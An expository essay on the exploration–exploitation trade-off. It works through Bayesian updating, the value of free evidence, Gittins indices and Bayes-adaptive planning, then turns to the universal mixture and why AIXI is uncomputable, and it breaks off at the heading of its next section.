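# Exploration and Bayesian updating over all possible models: what the framework captures and what it costs to compute

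## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The exploration–exploitation trade-off is the problem of deciding when to give up a good known option to learn about an uncertain one. Doctors running clinical trials, shops choosing which products to advertise and animals looking for food all face it. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) illustrates it with someone who has moved to a new city and, after some trial and error, has a favourite restaurant. Every evening, the newcomer can go back there (exploitation) or try somewhere else (exploration). Going back reliably provides a good meal but teaches the newcomer nothing about other restaurants. Trying a new place may lead to a bad evening, but finding a better restaurant would improve many later ones.

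Many proposed solutions add exploration as a separate component. An agent can occasionally pick an apparently worse option at random, or it can give options a bonus in proportion to how little it knows about them. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classifies three decades of such methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from reward. Some of these methods reward the agent for novelty even if it is never useful.

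The claim at issue here is that a Bayesian with a wide enough prior needs no separate rule for exploring. Such an agent considers every way the world might be, weighs the possibilities by their probability, and picks the course of action with the highest expected total reward. It should go to an untried restaurant only if that calculation favours it. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, write that Bayesian agents "do not face an exploration/exploitation dilemma". They blame the dilemma on methods that put no probabilities on models, which leave an agent looking for the policy that suits an environment it does not know. Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, had already written that Bayes-optimal behaviour avoids the dilemma because its definition includes gathering information. On this view, the newcomer still risks a bad meal but needs no further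 principle about how many bad meals are worth risking.

### Models, priors and Bayes' rule

A model, or hypothesis, is a complete account of how observations and rewards depend on what the agent does. For a single restaurant it can be as small as one number, the chance *p* that a meal there is good, with each meal independent of the last. A richer model might add that the kitchen is worse on Mondays or that the cook looks after regulars. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to its models before taking some evidence into account, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

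posterior weight of a model ∝ prior weight × probability the model gave to what the agent observed

The agent then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. This shifts weight from models that did not predict the evidence to models that did. Any possibility incompatible with the evidence drops to zero weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* stresses that if the evidence cannot tell two possibilities apart, the ratio of their weights stays the same.

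Suppose the newcomer has no idea about an untried restaurant and spreads the prior evenly over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. The expected success rate is then 1/2. If the newcomer's first meal there is good, a rate of 0.8 gets four times the weight of a rate of 0.2, because it made a good meal four times as likely. Over the whole range, the probability density changes from flat to 2*p*, and the expected rate becomes the integral of *p* × 2*p*, which is 2/3. After one bad meal, the density would instead be 2(1 − *p*) and the expected rate 1/3. Before the meal, the newcomer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average of the two possible updated estimates is 1/2, the same as the starting estimate. In general, Bayesians can expect evidence to change their estimates, but not to raise or lower them on average.

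With the same flat prior, *s* good meals out of *n* give an expected rate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace. Seven good meals out of ten give 8/12, or 2/3, the same estimate as one good meal from a single visit. A bad meal on the next visit would lower the estimate to 1/2 for the restaurant visited once, but only to 8/13, about 0.62, for the one visited ten times. An agent that looked only at its current estimates would treat the two restaurants alike, but the posterior distinguishes them. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) recommends using the posterior to choose actions because it holds everything the agent knows, including how unsure the agent is.

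A prior can be wide enough to rule nothing out and still make learning impossible. Suppose the newcomer spreads probability evenly over sequences of meals instead of over success rates, so that good-good-bad is exactly as likely as good-good-good, and so on for every length. After a hundred good meals, the chance that the next is good is still 1/2, because the sequences that continue with a good meal and a bad one started with equal weight and fit the evidence equally well. With that prior, there is no point in exploring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that Bayes' rule and the laws of probability do not by themselves settle whether seeing a hundred black ravens should raise one's confidence that the next will be black. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also want priors to be free from bias, which roughly means even-handed. But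 a prior can be even-handed about rates, which allows learning, or about sequences, which prevents it. Any claim about how Bayesians explore therefore depends on the kind of prior they have.

### Policies, discounting and the bandit problem

A policy is a rule that fixes the next action for every possible history. An example is "Try the new place tonight, return tomorrow if the meal is good, and otherwise go back to the favourite for ever." To score a policy, the agent calculates its average total reward under each model, then averages those values across the models using their prior weights. The result is the policy's expected utility, with reward as the measure of utility. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

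Most treatments also count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each step of delay. The score of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σₘ w(m) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | m, π]

where w(m) is the prior weight of model m, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything that could happen if m were true and the agent followed π. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value, and an endless stream of one unit per step is worth 10. With γ = 0.5 the same distant reward counts for less than 0.001 and the stream is worth 2. As *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out, a low γ gives little reason to explore, since most of the benefit of a discovery comes later, and the reason grows as γ approaches 1. Two diners with identical beliefs can rightly behave differently if one of them is leaving town on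 Friday.

"Optimal" here means optimal according to the agent's own prior. Fellows and colleagues observe that any other policy has a lower expected return under those beliefs, which is true by definition and doesn't show that the beliefs are any good. A Bayes-optimal agent also does worse than one that knew the facts from the start. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who loses time on the first run by braking a few times to find out how slippery the track is. A driver who already knew the track would not have needed to do this.

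The bandit problem is the simplest setting in which all this matters. It is named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Each option, or arm, pays out at an unknown rate. At every step the agent chooses one arm and sees only that arm's payoff. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the example of an online shop that shows one advertisement to each arriving customer. The shop learns whether the customer bought something, but never learns what the customer would have done after seeing a different advertisement. Regret is the reward lost over time compared with always taking the best option. If the best advertisement sells to 7% of customers and another sells to 5%, every thousand showings of the weaker one add 20 lost sales to the expected regret.

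In a standard bandit problem, pulling an arm changes only what the agent knows. This simplicity allows many discounted bandits to be solved exactly with the Gittins index. An arm's index is the guaranteed payoff per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payoff and pulling the arm, with the option to abandon the arm later. In richer problems, the action also changes the agent's situation, as when a customer adds a recommended product to their basket and then wants different things.

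### What a calculation can cost

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions so explicit that a machine can follow them without judgement. A quantity is computable if some algorithm produces it after finitely many steps or, for a number with endless digits, produces it to any desired accuracy. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers every one of them correctly. Alan Turing gave the classic example in 1936 when he showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, however fast the hardware.

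Many obstacles are milder and concern how long a solvable problem takes. As Mole (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity*, computer scientists measure the complexity of a task by how many simple operations it needs. How that number grows with the size of the problem matters most. Suppose the newcomer plans a month of dinners by writing out everything that could happen with two restaurants. Each evening has two choices and two outcomes, so every history splits into four. Ten evenings give about a million histories, and thirty give about 10¹⁸. Growth by a constant factor at each step is called exponential, and it soon exceeds what any computer can handle.

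A problem can have a huge number of possible histories and still be easy to solve. If each restaurant has a fixed success rate, the order of past meals makes no difference, and the newcomer can plan from four running totals, the numbers of good and bad meals at each place. After thirty evenings, those totals can take only 5,456 different combinations. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle but takes too much computation in all but small cases. To show that a problem is intractable, one has to argue that no such shortcut exists.

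Such arguments use complexity classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP contains those whose "yes" answers have a proof that an algorithm can check that quickly, even if finding the proof takes far longer. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but puts no limit on time. Everything in P is also in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE, since an algorithm can try every candidate proof in turn and reuse the same memory. Many regard the conjecture that P is strictly smaller than NP as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates quickly into it. A fast algorithm for one PSPACE-hard problem would therefore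 give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, so researchers take a proof of hardness as strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists.

### What "capture" could mean

The claim that Bayesian reasoning captures exploratory behaviour could mean that some prior would make the observed behaviour optimal, that an ideal agent with a wide prior would explore well, or that a real agent could carry out the calculation. An argument can settle one of these without settling the others. For example, the ideal policy could be excellent even if no algorithm can find it, but an agent that cannot compute the policy could not use it.

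It is easy, probably too easy, to find a prior that makes a person's behavior Bayes-optimal. Someone who eats at the same restaurant every night for forty years is acting optimally if their prior makes food poisoning likely at every other restaurant in town. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for agents whose models of the world include the agent itself. For any environment and any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make that policy the best response. Since some prior will fit constant exploration and another will fit a complete refusal to explore, finding a prior that fits explains neither behavior unless something else constrains the choice of prior. This could be independent evidence about what the person believes, or a requirement that one prior account for their choices across many tasks.

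The ideal agent trivially explores well when judged by its own prior. A more demanding standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to eventually act as well as one that knew the true environment and started from the same position. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, has a very wide prior that gives some weight to every environment a computer program can describe. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents of this type, warns against thinking of them as pure exploiters: "Bayes does explore (when it is Bayes optimal to do so)". The dispute is about when exploring is Bayes optimal. Meulemans and colleagues hold that agents with sufficiently broad priors seek out information they expect to raise their later rewards, but that this is often too little to overcome a firm belief that any departure from routine ends in catastrophe, because an agent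 with that belief never departs from routine and so never sees the evidence against it.

Fellows and colleagues say that an agent can always find a Bayes-optimal policy "given sufficient computational resources". They explain that the agent must maintain a posterior over complicated models, average over all of them, and solve a planning problem for every history it might reach. Littman grants that Bayes-optimal behaviour avoids the dilemma, but calls computing it intractable in general. *EUBRL* (2025) reaches the usual conclusion that agents generally have to approximate.

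An agent might behave roughly like the ideal one without doing the same calculations. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model to choose actions for reward alone, with no bonus for exploring. On a three-armed bandit whose payoff rates stayed the same for thirty episodes on average, it scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect knowledge. Thompson sampling, a simple rule that acts on one model drawn at random from the posterior, scored 0.61. The trained agent explored, but only when payoff rates persisted across episodes and it could remember enough of its history. When the rates changed after every episode, its score fell to 0.04, and when the experimenters cut its memory to the last 32 tokens, it did no better than chance.

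The experiment is decent evidence that exploration needs no separate reward, but much weaker evidence that the agent was weighing the value of information. The agent kept exploring in the bandit even when Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to zero, which removed any reason to value information for later episodes. They attribute this to an effect resembling Thompson sampling. The training data also came from actions that the experimenters had picked at random, so the agent never had to do its own exploring while it learned.

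## How exploration follows from maximising expected utility

The smallest problem in which exploring helps has two arms and two pulls. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.55. The other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent starts with a flat prior over that probability. Rewards are not discounted.

With one pull left, the agent should take the safe arm. Its expected reward is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the unknown arm, and there are no later pulls in which the agent could use what it learned.

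With two pulls left, the agent can try the unknown arm first. Half the time it pays, the expected rate rises to 2/3, and the agent pulls it again. The other half, the expected rate falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to the safe arm. The expected total is

0.5 + ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

Playing safe twice gives 1.10, which is less than exploring gives, so the agent should explore. The utility function contains only payoffs, with no bonus for curiosity. The agent gives up 0.05 on the first pull but gains about 0.058 on the second, because it can stay with the arm if it looks good and switch if it doesn't. If the agent already knew that the arm's rate was exactly 0.5, it would still give up 0.05 on the first pull but learn nothing, and the plan would be worth only 1.05.

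The advantage of exploring is small, and slight changes to the problem can reverse it. If the safe arm's reward were above 5/9 (about 0.556), or if the agent discounted the second pull by a factor below 6/7 (about 0.857), it should play safe twice. A longer future increases the advantage of exploring. With three pulls, starting with the unknown arm is worth 1.725, against 1.65 for playing safe throughout.

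### Good's theorem on free evidence

Now suppose the agent has a single pull left but can first watch a stranger pull the unknown arm. Without watching, it gets 0.55. If it watches, it will choose the unknown arm after a success and the safe arm after a failure, for an average of ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0.55, or about 0.608. Watching raises the average by about 0.058, the same as the gain on the second pull in the earlier problem, where the agent gave up 0.05 on the first pull to get the same information.

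The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at more evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility, as long as looking uses no resources. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability that rests on more evidence if every probability is correct relative to the evidence it rests on. Torsell finds the main idea of Good's answer in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also sketched a version in an unpublished note.

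The proof is short. Let the Hᵢ be the hypotheses that matter to the decision, and let u(a, Hᵢ) be the utility of act a if Hᵢ is true. For each act a and each possible result e of the look, define

f(a, e) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(e | Hᵢ) × u(a, Hᵢ)

Let f(a, e) be the part of act a's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is e. An agent that chooses without looking must take the same act in all those cases, so it can expect at most maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e). An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, so it expects Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e), which is never smaller. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and may set a different tax regime in each state. The government can do at least as well as with one national regime, because it could always choose the same regime everywhere.

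Looking is strictly better on average whenever the agent thinks it might see something that would make its original choice no longer the best. True evidence can still lead to a worse decision, as in an example from Pettigrew (2024), *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Staying in initially has the higher expected value, 8 compared with 7. If the person learns that it isn't raining, they go out, expecting 10. If it is windy, they get 6 and would have done better not to know. Finding out whether it was raining was still the right choice beforehand, because it raised the expected value from 8 to about 9.3.

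### Where free evidence can hurt

Good's proof depends on several premises, the most obvious being that the evidence is free. Ahmed and Salow take this to mean that getting it takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunities. When evidence isn't free, Pettigrew subtracts what is given up to get it from its benefit, and the result can be positive or negative. For example, if a safe arm yields 0.6, pulling the unknown arm first would lower the expected reward on that pull by 0.1 and raise it on the second by only 0.033, so an agent with two pulls should not try the unknown arm.

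The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose well. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he sees. If this prisoner took a free look at the unknown arm, he would choose the safe arm after a success and the unknown arm after a failure. That would average 0.442, so he should refuse to look and take the safe arm, which averages 0.55. Skyrms's "compulsive loser", who updates correctly and then picks the worst act, would also average 0.442 after looking.

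Good's theorem also requires that looking not change the facts that matter to the decision. Skyrms's example comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out who the villain is. This would spoil the novel, so the reader should decline. Schwarz concludes that the theorem is false as usually stated. But Skyrms had already made explicit the premise that the acts available after looking are equivalent to those available before. This excludes Schwarz's case, because reading a spoiled novel is not equivalent to reading an unspoiled one. The premise can also fail in games, where extra information can lower expected utility, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes. That paper is concerned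 with cases where actions alter the probabilities of the states.

The possible results must also exclude one another, so that the agent learns exactly one of them. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with no markings and a single hand that can point in 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell the hand's position only to within one place either way. If the hand is at 53, they learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. Suppose a bet on "odd" or on "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. A glance would then always lead the person to buy the losing bet, and they can work this out beforehand, so they should not look. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, which would make the example impossible. Pettigrew adds that the theorem fails for some alternatives to expected utility theory, including those that permit extra aversion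 to risk.

A standard bandit problem meets all of these conditions except that gathering information can mean giving up immediate reward. Each pull gives either a success or a failure, it doesn't change the arm's payoff rate, and the agent knows how it will respond to the result. The agent therefore only has to decide whether the information is worth the reward it may give up.

### The Gittins index

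Deciding whether to try the uncertain arm is harder when many pulls remain, because the result of each pull can affect whether to try it again. In the two-pull problem, the agent was indifferent between the arms when the safe arm's reward was 5/9 per pull. The Gittins index is the same kind of break-even reward for a problem in which the pulls continue forever and future rewards are discounted.

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, defines it with a retirement option. At each step the agent either pulls the uncertain arm or takes a known payoff λ. Once taking λ is the better choice, it stays better, because the agent learns nothing more about the arm while it isn't pulling it. Switching to λ therefore amounts to retiring on an income worth λ/(1 − γ). For an arm with a flat prior that has had s successes and f failures, write *m* for the expected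 rate (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The value of the problem is then

V(s, f) = max { m + γ[m V(s + 1, f) + (1 − m) V(s, f + 1)], λ/(1 − γ) }

The index is the λ at which the two options are worth the same. Edwards finds it by repeatedly guessing a value, working backwards from a distant final step to see whether the agent would retire, and halving the range of possible values.

A lower bound takes only a few lines. Let γ be 0.75, so that an endless payoff of 1 per step is worth 4, and take an arm that nobody has tried. Consider a simple plan: pull once, keep the arm for ever after a success, and retire after a failure. Its value is

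0.5 + 0.75 × (½ × ⅔ × 4 + ½ × 4λ) = 1.5 + 1.5λ

Retiring at once is worth 4λ. This equals the value of the plan when λ = 0.6, so the index is at least 0.6. It could be higher, because the plan keeps the arm however badly it does after the first success. A plan that also retires after a failure on the second pull raises the bound to about 0.618. The exact index is 0.621, according to *Gittens Index*, a glossary entry that reproduces values from Gittins's 1979 paper. An agent with this discount factor should therefore prefer an untried arm with an expected success rate of 0.5 to an arm with a known rate of 0.62.

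The difference of 0.121 looks like a bonus for uncertainty, but it comes entirely from payoffs the agent expects to collect later. It grows with patience. At γ = 0.9 the index of the same untried arm is 0.703, in the table that Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, presents. The table also shows when an agent should pick an arm with a lower expected rate. Starting from flat priors, a drug with one success and two failures has an expected rate of 0.40 and an index of 0.5163. A drug with five successes and six failures has a higher expected rate, 0.46, but an index of 0.5156. The next patient should get the drug with the shorter record. (Weber's slides put the two rates at 0.43 and 0.47, which counts the prior twice.)

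By the Gittins index theorem, an agent facing any number of arms maximises its expected discounted reward by always pulling the arm with the highest index. It can calculate each arm's index without considering the others. Weber repeats Peter Whittle's story about a distinguished colleague who said the problem could not be solved.

Weber's proof imagines a casino that charges for every pull. The charge for each arm starts at the arm's index, which is the highest charge at which a gambler who may stop at any time could still break even. When an arm does so badly that the gambler would rather stop, the casino lowers the charge just enough to keep the gambler playing, and it never raises a charge. No gambler can expect a profit, so the expected reward from any policy is at most the expected charges it pays. A gambler who always pulls the arm with the highest index breaks even and pays the largest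 charges first. With discounting, this order makes the expected total charges as large as possible. The gambler's expected reward equals that total, so no other policy can earn more in expectation.

The argument needs three conditions:

- The arms are independent, so pulling one teaches the agent nothing about the others. Two restaurants that share a chef would violate this.
- An arm stays frozen while the agent is not pulling it. A restaurant that might change hands while the newcomer eats elsewhere would not.
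- The agent discounts geometrically, by the same factor at every step, over an endless future. The two-pull problem fails this condition, since the value of a look there drops to nothing at the last pull.

Because the arms are independent and an arm stays frozen while it isn't played, the charges for an arm come in the same order no matter when the gambler plays it. Geometric discounting ensures that a delay shrinks all of an arm's later payoffs in the same proportion. When these conditions hold, the indices are often quick to calculate. Edwards computed them for 5,151 belief states of a success-or-failure arm in just over four minutes on one workstation. But an agent that follows the index exactly can still abandon the better arm. With a safe payoff of 0.6 and γ = 0.75, it should drop a previously untried arm after a single failure, even though there is still a 16% chance that the arm's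 true rate is above 0.6.

### When actions also change the situation

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. An agent that knows those probabilities can plan from s alone, but one that doesn't also needs to keep track of what it has learned.

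The solution is to treat the agent's posterior, b, as part of the state. Richard Bellman took this step in the 1950s, and J. J. Martin developed it in a 1967 book on Markov chains with unknown probabilities. Michael Duff's 2002 thesis studied the result under the name by which researchers now know it, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its value equation is

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σ P(s′, r | s, a, b) × [r + γV(s′, b′)]

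where the sum runs over every possible next state and reward. The probability of each outcome is an average over the agent's models, P(s′, r | s, a, b) = Σₘ b(m) × P(s′, r | s, a, m). Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′.

This equation contains no unknown probabilities. Even if the agent doesn't know how the world works, it knows how likely it thinks each outcome is and what it would believe afterwards. A policy that achieves the maximum at every step is Bayes-optimal, and it never needs to choose at random. For a bandit with one unknown arm and a retirement option, s drops out, b reduces to the counts of successes and failures, and the equation becomes the one that defines the Gittins index.

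An agent has an incentive to explore because its beliefs will change from b to b′. If it planned as if they would never change, using b in place of b′, then in the two-pull problem it would value trying the unknown arm first at 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, and would play safe. Allowing for the update raises that value to 1.108.

Including the physical state lets the agent plan for information that is several steps away. Suppose the untried restaurant is in another town, and getting there takes a whole evening on which the newcomer neither eats well nor learns anything. Someone who considered only what the next action would teach them would never go. In the value equation, the trip's value includes what the newcomer can find out after arriving. This generality requires the agent to plan over a number of belief states that can grow very quickly.

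### Curiosity for its own sake

All these agents explore because they expect to gain more utility later. A fair objection is that the argument so far does not explain why people also want to know things they never expect to use.

Some curiosity that looks idle may still be useful. People rarely know which decisions they will face, and Pettigrew shows that Good's theorem still holds under this uncertainty, provided the agent also updates on which decision it faces. Someone who reads about restaurants in a city they have no plans to visit might find the information useful later. But this can't explain why anyone would try the unknown arm on the last pull.

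Pettigrew also suggests counting accurate beliefs as valuable in themselves. The Brier score, one measure of accuracy, penalises a belief by the square of the difference between the probability someone gives to a statement and its truth value, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that free evidence never lowers expected accuracy on any of a broad class of measures that includes this one, again provided that the possible results exclude one another. Expected accuracy rises whenever the evidence might change the agent's beliefs. An agent can then maximise a weighted sum of accuracy and reward. It can also give some questions more weight than others, which is how Pettigrew explains why someone might prefer learning a little about the fundamental nature of reality to learning a lot about the number of blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn.

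In the last-pull example with the safe arm at 0.55, an agent might also want to know whether the unknown arm succeeds more than half the time. It initially assigns this a probability of 1/2, which gives an expected penalty of 0.25. A success would raise the probability to 3/4 and a failure would lower it to 1/4, and either way the expected penalty falls to 0.1875. Pulling the unknown arm therefore improves expected accuracy by 0.0625 but reduces expected reward by 0.05. If the agent values a unit of accuracy at more than 0.8 units of reward, it should try the arm, even though it will never pull it again.

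This only partly answers the objection. The agent still needs no separate rule for exploring, but its curiosity is now part of its utility function and doesn't follow from wanting reward. An exchange rate chosen after the fact also explains as little as a prior chosen that way, because trying the unknown arm on the last pull is rational if the rate is above 0.8 and irrational if it is lower.

The two motives lead to different behaviour over time. Pettigrew points out that practical reasons to inquire can run out, because at some point no evidence the agent has the resources to gather would change its decision. Someone who cares about accuracy can expect to gain from further evidence as long as they are uncertain, and has a reason to stop only when that evidence is unavailable or would take too many resources to gather.

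## Putting every computable model into the prior

No prior can give positive weight to every model. At most ten models can have a weight of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a hundredth or more, and so on, so the models with positive weight always fit on a numbered list. But even for one restaurant where every meal is either good or bad, there are more endless sequences of meals than any list can hold. A flat prior over success rates covers more models than a list could, but it gives each of them zero weight, and the strongest guarantees about learning require positive weight on the true model.

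In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over the models that a computer program can describe. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be listed. They can describe a kitchen that is worse on Mondays, a cook who looks after regulars, or any physical theory with computable laws. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) points out that restricting the prior to computable models is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. He repeats the statistician Schervish's quip that, as far as anyone knows, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

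### Building the universal mixture

The construction starts with a list of programs. Each one reads what the agent has done and seen so far and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. No algorithm can list all the programs that always give an answer and no others. Suppose an algorithm could list every program that takes a number and always returns a number. Then one could write a program that takes *k*, runs the *k*th program on the list with input *k*, and adds one to the result. This program always returns a number, but it differs from every program on the list, so the list is incomplete. To cover every computable model, the list therefore has to include programs that sometimes run forever without answering. Their probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the mathematics allows for this.

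The programs are written in a binary code in which no program is the beginning of another. The prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, which is the chance that a series of fair coin tosses would begin with that program. A series of tosses can begin with at most one program, so the weights add up to at most 1.

The universal mixture is the weighted sum:

ξ(observations | actions) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) × ν(observations | actions)

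Here ν ranges over the environments on the list, and rewards count as part of the observations. K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also gives an equivalent definition, the probability that a universal machine, which can run any program, outputs those observations when it is fed random bits and given those actions.

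Suppose one model treats every meal as a fair coin toss, while another takes ten more bits to write down and predicts each meal exactly. The longer model starts with about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight. Each correct prediction doubles its relative weight, so the two have equal weight after ten meals. After twenty, the longer model has about a thousand times the shorter one's weight.

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for this universal mixture, meaning that it maximizes expected discounted reward with the mixture as its prior. If two actions tie for best, AIXI may take either. Exploration doesn't appear in the definition, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, that AIXI solves the exploration problem "implicitly".

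### What the prior secures

The guarantees for passive prediction follow from one inequality. Suppose μ is the true environment. The mixture contains the term 2^−K(μ) × μ(x), and no other term is negative, so for every sequence x

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x)

A forecaster's log loss on an outcome is −log₂ of the probability it gave that outcome. The loss is zero for a probability of 1 and one bit for a probability of 1/2. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence.

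If the true sequence is deterministic, the informed forecaster loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most K(μ) bits in total. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the true outcome a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can make at most K(μ) such mistakes, or 100 for a pattern whose shortest program is 100 bits long. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) describes the Bayesian bound as "the number of bits a teacher needs to tell us the truth".

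This bound depends on averaging over all the models. Legg and colleagues compare it with the bound for a learner that always uses the single most probable model. If the true model has a prior weight of 2^−20, the bound on total expected error is about 14 for the averaging learner and about 22 million for the single-model learner, which often does much better than its bound.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the universal machine used as the reference. But any universal machine can run programs written for any other, using an interpreter of fixed length. Changing the reference machine therefore changes K, and with it the bound on errors, by at most a constant, a result known as the invariance theorem.

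The constant can be very large. If the reference machine has no programs shorter than a thousand bits, the bound guarantees nothing about the first thousand predictions. Sterkenburg adds that two universal mixtures need not converge on the same predictions for every sequence. He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The mixture is reliable because it gives positive weight to every model on the list, and it would still be reliable in the long run if the weights did not depend on program length.

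Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. A passive forecaster sees the next outcome whatever it believes, so evidence eventually corrects a poor prior, but an agent's beliefs affect which evidence it gets. AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but in general it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. With a bad reference machine, it may therefore keep to a poor policy indefinitely.

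### Why no program can compute it

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction, showed that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. One can construct the sequence by making each next outcome the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or either one if the two are tied. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the true next outcome a probability above 1/2.

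Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of a good meal is easy to defeat if we choose each meal based on its current estimate. The estimate starts at 1/2, so we make the first meal bad. It falls to 1/3, so we make the second good. It returns to 1/2, so we make the third bad, and so on. The meals alternate between bad and good, a pattern most people would notice after a few meals but Laplace's rule never detects. We could add a test for alternation, but a different sequence would defeat the new predictor.

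Since the universal mixture learns every computable sequence, it can't be computable. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, contains a similar proof for AIXI. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, someone could write an environment that runs this program and gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives the maximum reward forever.

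This environment is computable, so it has some prior weight *w*. While AIXI follows its own policy, it gets no reward, so the expected value of continuing eventually falls below *w*, on a scale where the maximum reward forever is worth 1. But the environment remains consistent with everything AIXI has observed, so its weight is still at least *w*, and departing is worth at least *w*. AIXI should therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

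### How far beyond computation it lies

Some uncomputable quantities are easier to approach than others. For some, a program can produce a series of estimates that only rise and that get as close as one likes to the true value. A quantity is limit computable if a program's estimates converge on it but may move in either direction, so that nobody can tell how close the latest one is. Going further takes an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will stop. Leike's thesis places the mixture and AIXI on this scale:

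| Quantity | How a program can approach it |
|---|---|
| Probability of a whole sequence under the mixture | By estimates that only rise |
| Probability of the next observation, given the past | In the limit |
| The same probability if the mixture leaves out programs that stall | Not even in the limit, for some reference machines |
| An action within a fixed margin of the best, by AIXI's prior | In the limit |
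| AIXI's exact choice of action | In the limit with the help of a halting oracle |

The difference between the last two rows comes from ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates get ever closer, but no finite number of estimates can show that the values are equal. An agent that accepts a small shortfall doesn't have to determine whether they are equal, and it can let the shortfall shrink towards zero over time. Leike also describes a limit-computable agent that adds periods of exploration. In every computable environment, its performance eventually matches the optimum on average over time, provided its planning horizon doesn't grow too quickly.

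The problem is much easier for an agent that knows its environment. If the environment and the discount function are computable, and the environment never stalls, an ordinary program can find actions within any fixed margin of the best. The uncertainty over all programs is therefore what makes even near-optimal behaviour uncomputable.

Sterkenburg argues that limit computability is less useful than it sounds. Anyone using the estimates has to stop at some point and make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor and fails by Putnam's argument. If no computable rule decides, a computer can't carry out the procedure. Defining a broader class of predictors, such as all limit-computable ones, doesn't help either, because a version of the diagonal argument works at every level of the hierarchy. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction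 method exists if it must both learn everything and be computable, though some would call Solomonoff's approach the best available compromise between the two.

### What computable learners can do

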